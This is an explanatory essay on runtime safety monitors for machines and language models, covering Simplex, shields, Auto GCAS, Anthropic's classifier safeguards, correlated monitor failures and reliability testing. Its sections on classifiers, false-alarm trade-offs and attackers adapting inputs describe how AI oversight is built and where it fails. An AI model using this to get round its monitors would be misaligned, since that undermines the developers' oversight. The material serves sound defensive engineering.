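Many monitors for machines follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The system has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, and a trusted controller, which performs worse but is simple enough to verify. Decision logic chooses between them at every step. Engineers have to verify only the trusted controller and the decision logic. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) says this is easier because neither has to pursue the advanced controller's more complicated goals.

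The decision logic must switch while the trusted controller can still prevent an accident. The states from which it can do so make up the recoverable region, R. If A is the set of all acceptable states, and φ(t; x) is the state the system reaches when the trusted controller starts from x and runs for t seconds, then

R = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }.

R is usually smaller than A. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything, so its state is still acceptable, but no controller can prevent the crash.

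Suppose the trusted controller in a car simply brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A car moving at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if the distance d to the wall is at least that. The decision logic runs every tenth of a second and works as follows:

1. The car is 28 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second. The advanced controller asks to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.
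2. The decision logic predicts the next state, which is 25.99 metres from the wall at 20.2 metres per second. Stopping from there takes 25.50 metres, so it allows the action.
3. The advanced controller asks to accelerate again. The predicted state is now 23.96 metres from the wall at 20.4 metres per second, and stopping would take 26.01 metres. The decision logic rejects the action and switches to the trusted controller.
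4. The car brakes from its current position and stops with about half a metre to spare.

If the decision logic had checked only the car's current state, it would have allowed the second acceleration, and the car would have hit the wall.

For most machines the region is much harder to calculate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common approximation, an ellipsoid of states that satisfy xᵀPx < 1, where x lists quantities such as position and speed, and the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape. Such shapes often leave out many states from which the system could recover. Alternatively, the decision logic can simulate the trusted controller during operation and check that it reaches a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. This works for more complicated machines, but it needs more onboard computing power, and the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead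 it runs.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses simulation in this way, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and carries out the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to a cockpit warning or three radio calls from the instructor. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

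### How a shield computes its allowed actions

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, so the controller may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid walls. A shield can prevent these crashes by replacing unsafe actions during training, and engineers can keep it in place afterwards. Many shields use a model of the environment to calculate which actions leave at least one safe way to continue, instead of relying on one trusted controller.

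In a simple example, a cart moves towards a wall along a track divided into cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the controller can lower the speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, and the cart then moves that number of cells. It crashes if there are too few free cells ahead.

The designers work backwards from the crashes. They first mark every state in which all the available actions cause a crash. At speed 3 with one free cell, even braking moves the cart two cells, so they mark that state. For the same reason, they mark speeds 2 and 3 with no free cells. They then mark any state in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking puts the cart at speed 2 with no free cells, so they mark this state too. Another pass adds no states, so the calculation ends.

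In symbols, if S₀ is the set of states that are not crashes, each pass computes

S_{k+1} = { s in S_k : some action has all its possible results in S_k },

and the passes stop when the set no longer shrinks. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in the final set. At speed 2 with four free cells, the cart may brake or keep its speed. Speeding up would take it to speed 3 with one free cell, which is marked, so the shield blocks that action. The controller remains free to choose between the other two.

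A track of 100 cells has only about 400 states, but six quantities with 100 possible values each have a trillion combinations, so designers of larger systems have to simplify the model. The guarantee also holds only for the model, so if the real track is icy and the cart sometimes fails to slow down, an action the shield allows can cause a crash. Designers can include failed braking in the model as a possible outcome, but the shield will then keep the cart slower on dry days too.

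### Classifiers for language models

No known equation determines whether a language model's response is safe, so developers train other models to judge the text. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop people from obtaining help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and responses of each kind, and the researchers added translations and paraphrases before training two classifiers on the combined data.

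One classifier screens the user's input. The other scores the response after every token (a word or part of a word), using the text so far to predict whether the complete response will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

In automated tests, the model alone refused 14% of attempts to get around its safeguards, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

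The successor is much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model computes anyway:

p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. For one mid-sized model, they estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.

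The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the response together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the probe's alarm leads only to another check, the probe can have a fairly high false-alarm rate without annoying users.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. People tried to defeat each one, and the researchers counted the serious vulnerabilities they found:

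| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic flagged | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, and the fall in cost is the clearest result. The last row's vulnerability rate comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so that system's advantage over the two above it could be chance. Anthropic compares the final system's false-alarm rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but a newer version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the probe. The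 0.05% is a share of all traffic, which may include some real attacks.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a fallback for its most capable public models. When a classifier flags certain requests about biology, cybersecurity or AI development, a weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The weaker model can still help with harmless questions but is less useful for harmful ones.

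### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that sounds accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, and the monitor catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. A million inputs will include 100 that trigger the fault. The monitor catches 95 of them and misses five. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

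95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that trigger the fault, c is the monitor's coverage and f is its false-alarm rate,

P(fault | alarm) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on coverage c. Perfect coverage would raise that share only to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one normal input in 10,500.

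If a person spends five minutes checking each alarm, finding those 95 faults takes about 840 hours. After dozens of false alarms in a row, that person will probably check less carefully. Some people switch the monitor off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If it also catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the alarms are now real, but the share of faults caught has fallen from 95% to 90%. In practice, the two checks' mistakes will not be fully independent, because an image that confuses one detector is more likely to confuse another.

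Designers can also make the monitor wait longer before it intervenes. The developers of Auto GCAS used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. But 1.5 seconds leaves little room for an error in the terrain map. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers but gives less protection.

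The right balance between missed faults and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lift doors should hardly ever miss a person standing in the way, even if that means more false alarms, because passengers can usually take the stairs. Anthropic made a similar choice when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic later described harmless uses in more detail in the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The model still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

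### Faults that nobody foresaw

A monitor that recognises particular conditions will miss faults that arise in others. Vardal and colleagues trained theirs on haze and blur, so it might not react to low orange light unless the training images included orange haze. A shield has the same weakness. If its model contains walls but no pedestrians, it will not stop the cart from hitting a pedestrian.

The usual remedy is to add monitors that do not depend on a list of causes, such as a detector of unfamiliar inputs or a check on the car's speed relative to other traffic. But their false alarms add up. Five independent monitors that each flag 1% of normal inputs will together flag about 4.9%. Monitors that watch for effects also react later than those that watch for causes.

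### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useless once the system has left the recoverable region. The car in the earlier example had half a metre to spare because the decision logic had its exact position and the brakes worked at once. If the sensors and brakes together took half a second to respond, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel another 10 metres before it began to slow.

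Engineers deal with this by switching early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks. For the car, a tenth of a second between checks adds 2 metres and the half-second delay adds 10, so it must start braking 37 metres from the wall instead of 25. The advanced controller can no longer use those 12 metres, even in the many cases where it would have stopped by itself.

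Rules that suppress brief glitches also delay detection. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with its heading 10 degrees off moves nearly 9 metres sideways in ten seconds. With a shorter wait, the monitor would catch the problem sooner but raise more alarms over errors that the steering was about to correct.

A language model's user may read part of a harmful response before the classifier stops it. Developers could hold back each response until the classifier has checked all of it, but users would then wait longer for every answer, including harmless ones.

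### Fallbacks that do not suit the situation

Pulling up hard usually saves a diving aircraft, but it could be disastrous while the aircraft is connected to a tanker. Auto GCAS therefore does not activate during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, which leaves the pilot without its protection. Its designers put these rules ahead of preventing collisions, under the headings "do no harm" and "do not interfere".

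A monitor with several fallbacks leaves fewer gaps. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres. But the decision logic must then choose correctly, which makes it harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This design might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone. A system that handled both dangers together could look for a manoeuvre to avoid both, but it would take longer to build and cost more.

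The fallback may also be faulty. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback's safety with checks during operation. The fallback proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and the decision logic tests it. If the plan fails the test, the system uses the last one that passed. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues used one to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, although it occasionally produced unsafe commands. The system needs enough computing power to test each plan in time, and the tests are only as accurate as the model they use.

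### Rapid switching

A system near its threshold may switch repeatedly between controllers, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a car must keep 30 metres behind a lorry. At 29 metres the trusted controller brakes, and the gap widens to 30. The advanced controller then takes over and speeds up, the gap shrinks to 29, and the trusted controller brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out machinery and make passengers uncomfortable.

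One solution is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until some further condition holds. The car might keep its trusted controller until the gap reaches 40 metres. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain. After a Fable model hands over a request, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Latches are simple and effective, but they keep the system on its less capable component for longer, and one false alarm can affect many later requests.

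Engineers can also correct the advanced controller's action instead of replacing it. If the controller asks for u_des, the monitor finds the closest safe action u:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the safety constraints.

The car would then ease off gradually as it approached the lorry. This is smoother than switching, but it requires more computation and a more detailed mathematical model of how each action affects safety. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary, although *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that blended designs are difficult to certify.

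### Blind spots shared with the component

A second neural network could check the sign reader by reading the same images. But if engineers trained both on the same daytime photographs, both may misread a sign as 80 at dusk, and the monitor will miss the error. A dirty lens can also cause both to misread a sign, even if they were trained differently.

Simplex is vulnerable to this because the decision logic and both controllers often use the same estimate of the machine's position. Crenshaw worked with a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided, partly because their camera tracking system was unreliable. Crenshaw changed the tracking system to report a confidence level for each car's position, so that other components could stop any car whose position was uncertain. In trials, the new system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

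The best protection is a source of information that the component does not use, such as the speed-limit map, radar or a separate position sensor. These sources add cost, need maintenance, and can themselves be wrong when they disagree with the component. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own sources, because a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

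Where no independent source exists, designers can at least build monitors that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different monitors gave to attempted attacks. The scores of a probe, which reads the model's own activations, agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. Because the study compared monitors only with each other, it does not show how often the probe fails on the same requests as the model, and the reliability of the whole system depends on that rate.

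## How much reliability does a monitor add?

A monitor makes a system more reliable only when the component fails and the monitor catches the failure. Its accuracy on typical inputs can be a poor predictor of how much reliability it adds, because inputs that cause the component to fail may also cause the monitor to fail. Reliability engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with pairs of conventional programs for aircraft and nuclear plants. Many of their findings also apply to learned components, but one of the most useful rarely applies to learned monitors.

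### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as a road sign to read or an overheating reactor to shut down. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from actual use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula for a system that always responds to the same demand in the same way:

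pfd = Σ P(x) F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting demand x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't.

The pfd depends on the user as well as the system. Suppose the sign reader misreads one sign in ten at dusk and none by day. Its pfd is 0.001 for a driver who passes 1% of their signs at dusk, and 0.01 for a driver who passes 10% of them at dusk.

For the same reason, the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. So repairing a very rare fault has almost no benefit, and a single regression could easily outweigh that benefit.

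### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the sign reader misreads one sign in 1,000, and a monitor would miss an error on one sign in 1,000. The two must fail independently for us to multiply these rates and conclude that one misreading in a million signs gets through.

Now suppose that all the failures happen at dusk. Only 1% of signs are seen at dusk, when the network misreads one in ten and the monitor would miss one in ten. Each still has an overall failure probability of 0.001. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of signs, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times worse than multiplying the two overall probabilities would give, although still ten times better than the network alone.

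The general formula is

P(both fail) = p_c × p_m + Cov(c, m).

Here c is the chance that the component fails in a given kind of situation, m is the chance that the monitor fails in it, and p_c and p_m are their averages over all situations. The covariance, Cov(c, m), is the average of c × m minus the product of the averages. In the example it is 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099, which accounts for 99% of the failures that get through. The formula assumes that the component and monitor fail independently within each kind of situation, so dividing situations more finely may reveal more covariance.

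The monitor in this example works on 99.9% of signs, but its coverage is only 90%, because coverage counts only the signs that the network misreads. The covariance can also be negative. If all the monitor's misses were in daylight, it would catch every misreading at dusk. This is the mathematical reason to use a monitor that relies on the map or radar instead of a second camera network. But engineers seldom know the covariance in advance, and measuring it means waiting for the component and the monitor to fail together.

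### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its proponents expected independently written programs to fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

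Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 cases, while about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together much more often than the average pair. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same case, but program 20 failed on all 323 cases where program 8 failed. Although program 20 was right 99.9% of the time, as a check on program 8 it could have helped only where their wrong answers differed.

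The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. These mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem, so working separately did not prevent them.

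Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the task was too small to allow much variety, that the student programmers had followed no strict development process, and that a better process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the teams removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

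In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test it and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. They clearly had the stronger argument on independence. A stricter process might still produce fewer shared failures, but the critics had not measured that.

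Knight and Leveson report that extra versions reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many programs for one specification. If the same model writes all the programs, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

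### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid the covariance. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system had to meet a pfd of one in 1,000. It has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have no design faults.

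Let p be the probability that the complicated component fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple monitor is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if the component fails and the monitor does not catch it. A perfect monitor always catches it, so the system can fail only if the monitor is imperfect.
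2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, that it misses every failure of the component. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that the component fails and the monitor is imperfect.
3. Whether the monitor is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If p and q are known, a failure of the component on a particular demand therefore reveals nothing about whether the monitor is perfect. The two events are independent, and

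P(system fails) ≤ p × q.

If the component fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

This result still holds when demands are difficult, unlike the one for the sign reader. Difficult demands would make an imperfect monitor more likely to fail, but the second step already assumes that it fails every time it matters.

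In practice, assessors have to estimate p and q, and the same mistake could make both estimates too low. For example, the designers of the component and the monitor may have started from the same wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that some common cause defeats both:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to about two in 100,000. With C included, better components would not help much. If p and q were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but adding C would bring the bound to about one in 100,000.

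### What "perfect" means

A perfect monitor, in this sense, never suffers a critical failure, however long it is used, though it may have an ugly display or break a minor requirement. Evidence for perfection can include a very simple design, a precise statement of the critical properties and a computer-checked proof that the monitor enforces them. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for software with such evidence.

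A single critical failure in testing invalidates the claim. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, also points out that the worst-case assumption is odd, because it implies that the monitor is either perfect or no better than the component it monitors. Engineers may reasonably doubt that this describes any real monitor, even if the assumption errs on the safe side.

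Developers can rarely claim that a learned monitor is perfect. They usually have no exact specification to prove it against, and they have often already seen it miss something, as happened when Anthropic tested its classifiers. Once they know of a miss, q is 1 and the bound is p, so the bound shows no benefit from the monitor. The monitor may still catch most failures, but they have to measure its coverage to find out.

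The rule that stops a car before it gets too close to a wall is a better candidate, because its designers can state it as a formula. They could also prove that a program correctly compares the sign reader's output with a map, but the map might be wrong about a particular road. Whether the map is right varies from one demand to another, so Littlewood and Rushby would count it as a matter of reliability, which a proof of the program would not settle.

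### Quasi-perfect channels

A monitor that fails once in a billion demands is imperfect, though few users would ever notice. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore call a monitor, or "channel", quasi-perfect if its pfd is no higher than some tiny threshold ε. If q is now the probability that the monitor is worse than this, then

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − q) + p × q.

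If p and q keep their earlier values and ε is one in ten million, the bound rises by only about 1%, from 1 in 100,000 to 1.01 in 100,000.

The threshold ε depends on how long the system will be in use. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor whose protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε has to be about one in 10,000. That value would be close enough to perfect for a single plant, but it would raise the general bound to about 11 in 100,000.

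The main advantage of quasi-perfection, the new definition, is that testing can support it. A monitor that runs for a long time without failing may be perfect or may fail only very rarely, and no number of tests can distinguish the two. Under the most cautious assumptions, even endless success raises confidence in quasi-perfection, which covers both possibilities, but not in perfection.

But the upper limit on q changes little until the number of tests is comparable to 1/ε. Zhao and colleagues worked through a case with ε at one in a million and starting beliefs loosely based on Knight and Leveson's programs. The upper limit was 78% after one successful test, 74% after 100,000, and 0.014% after ten million.

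So this relaxation helps a learned monitor only if its misses are extremely rare. It also helps little against people trying to defeat the monitor. As Zhao notes, attackers can adapt their inputs to the defences, so those inputs need not resemble the ordinary use from which the pfd is calculated.

### Monitors that act when they should not

All these bounds concern failures that the monitor should stop. A monitor can also cause harm by acting when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby combine the two in a formula for risk:

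risk per hour ≤ c₁(M₁ + F × q₁) + c₂(M₂ + G × q₂)

The first bracket is an upper bound on the rate of failures that the monitor misses, each of which costs c₁. F is how often the component fails, and q₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures. The second bracket is an upper bound on the rate of unnecessary interventions, each of which costs c₂. G is how often the monitor would intervene unnecessarily if it had a fault that made it do so, and q₂ is the probability that it has such a fault. M₁ and M₂ cover faults in anything the component and monitor share, such as a sensor.

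The component's failure rate F appears only in the first bracket. A reliable component makes missed failures rare but doesn't reduce unnecessary interventions, which can happen at any time. For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby think a q₁ of one in 1,000 already reduces risk considerably, while q₂ may have to be as low as one in a million if a wrong intervention is dangerous. Testing can relax this requirement by showing that G is small.

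Suppose a car's controller would cause an accident once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor prevents nearly all of these accidents but brakes hard for no reason once in 100 hours. The monitor then causes about 100 needless stops for each accident it prevents. It is worthwhile only if a needless stop does less than a hundredth of the harm of an accident.

A monitor made a dangerous intervention of this kind on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The monitor, on an Airbus A300, treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have prevented this.

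Trying too hard to avoid false alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect this rule was meant to prevent false alarms. They recommend instead monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

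### Proving a repair by testing

Engineers who repair the component instead can try to show by testing that the new version is reliable enough. If its pfd is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below p, they need enough trials to bring this down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Demonstrating a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 474,000 in total.

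The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and randomly sampled from actual use, that the component does not change during them, and that the engineers can recognise every failure. All these assumptions are hard to meet for a sign reader. A thousand cars on the same motorway pass the same signs in the same weather, so their trials are far from independent. If people label the signs and get one in 1,000 wrong, even a perfect network will appear to fail in about 300 of the 300,000 trials.

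Stricter targets are impractical to verify by testing. For the most critical aircraft functions, regulators require a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, and demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding level of software, even though such testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

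A simple monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. Showing that the component's pfd is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. If engineers can also justify a one in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound on the system's pfd is about one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 trials to show by testing alone. The rest of the evidence comes from analysis of the monitor, so the bound depends on the quality of that analysis.

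A learned monitor does not reduce the amount of testing needed if the evidence comes from ordinary use. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of the component's failures, engineers need to see it catch about 300 failures without missing any. If the component fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 demands, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. Engineers can collect failures faster by looking for difficult cases, but the failures they find may not be typical of those that occur in use.

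### When earlier evidence still counts

A component's test record does not automatically carry over after a repair. Suppose a sign reader failed three times in 300,000 trials, and engineers retrain it until it reads those three signs correctly. They cannot count this as 300,000 trials without a failure, because the new network has not been tested on most of those signs, and retraining may have made it misread some that the old network read correctly. Adding a monitor leaves the component's own record intact, although later training of the component may change how much the monitor catches.

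Some of the old evidence can still be useful. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious statistical method for using knowledge of an old system to assess a replacement that engineers believe is better. If engineers are 95% confident that the old version's pfd was below one in 100,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets the same limit. For a neural network, they would need good evidence to support that 90% confidence, since repairs so often cause regressions.

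The evidence is stronger if the repair provably affects only some inputs. When a patch network changes nothing outside a known region, the old trials outside that region still apply, and engineers need new trials only inside it.

Engineers can also test a repair by replaying old inputs. A repaired sign reader could quickly read 300,000 stored photographs. If it gets none wrong that the old version got right, and the engineers did not use these photographs to make or choose the repair, they can be 95% confident that regressions affect fewer than one sign in 100,000. They learn little from this about how many failures like the original three remain. Replay would not work for a flight controller, because a different controller would have flown the aircraft into different situations.

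Even an unchanged component may need new evidence if its use changes. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses using a product's service history to justify moving it to a new environment, and notes that simple statistical models impose very restrictive requirements for this. For instance, a sign reader's record in one country is little evidence of how well it will read another country's signs.

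Large systems have so much evidence that engineers can lose track of what a change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each test result or analysis with the versions of everything it was based on, so that software can flag outdated ones. The list would be long for a language-model service, since Zhao includes the system prompt, filters and routing as well as the model's weights. Adding one line to the prompt could therefore make earlier trials out of date.

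## What happened when the two were tested against each other?

A few researchers have tested repair and monitoring on the same problem. The most direct comparison is *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), which used small simulated machines. The researchers added new obstacles to a controller's environment and compared a one-time repair with a shield. Others have run similar comparisons on language models, with conflicting results.

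### New obstacles for a trained controller

Lv and colleagues start with a neural controller that already has a proof of safety. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the machine a number. If the controller takes the machine from state x to state x′ in one step, B must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 wherever the machine may start.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
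- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) in every state that is not unsafe, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

B starts at or below zero, and the last condition keeps it there. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the machine never reaches one.

Suppose a cart starts between 0 and 1 metre along a track with a wall at 8 metres. Each step takes the cart from x to x/2 + 2, so it approaches 4 metres but never passes it. The function B(x) = x − 5 is a barrier certificate for this system, with λ = 0.5. If someone then leaves a box between 4.5 and 5 metres, the cart still can't hit it, but the certificate no longer proves this because B(4.5) is −0.5. Changing the function to x − 4.2 restores the proof without changing the controller. If the box is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres instead, a cart that starts at 0 hits it on the second step, so the controller has to change too.

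The repair method deals with both cases. It draws a region around the new obstacle, which by default extends twice the obstacle's width beyond it on each side, and changes nothing outside. It then tries up to three stages:

1. It keeps an existing controller and most of an existing certificate, which is itself a neural network, and recalculates only the weights in the certificate's last layer. The conditions are linear in these weights, so linear programming can find suitable values if there are any.
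2. If there are none, it also adjusts the controller in small steps, and recalculates the certificate's last layer after each one.
3. If this takes too long, it trains a new controller and certificate for the region from scratch.

The method checks the conditions on a grid of points, with a safety margin that covers the states in between. Finally, it checks that the proof still holds when the machine enters or leaves the region.

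Lv and colleagues tested local repair on four systems: two small benchmarks called B1 and B2, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. They added five obstacles to each, one after another, and local repair handled all 20. Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded within two hours only three times, for the first obstacle on B1, B2 and the car. Local repair was 17.3 times faster on average in those three cases, but the individual figures were about 22, 26 and 3.5.

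The first repair was often the slowest. On the pendulum, it went through all three stages and took 932 seconds. Each later repair took about 85 seconds, because the method started from the previous repair and only had to recalculate the last layer. Shrinking the region to 60% of the usual margin made repair fail on all four tasks, while enlarging it to 140% meant that every task needed the second or third stage.

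To compare repair with shielding, Lv and colleagues ran each task 200 times with one, two and three obstacles. They measured the total time spent on repairs and the total time spent on the shield's checks and interventions. On B1 with three obstacles, repair took 95.7 seconds and shielding took 573.2, with 1,354 interventions. All 200 runs succeeded after the repair, compared with 97% under the shield. Repair also took less time and earned a higher average reward in the other 11 combinations of task and obstacles. The shield matched repair's 100% success rate in ten of the 12 combinations, and reached 99% on B2 with three obstacles.

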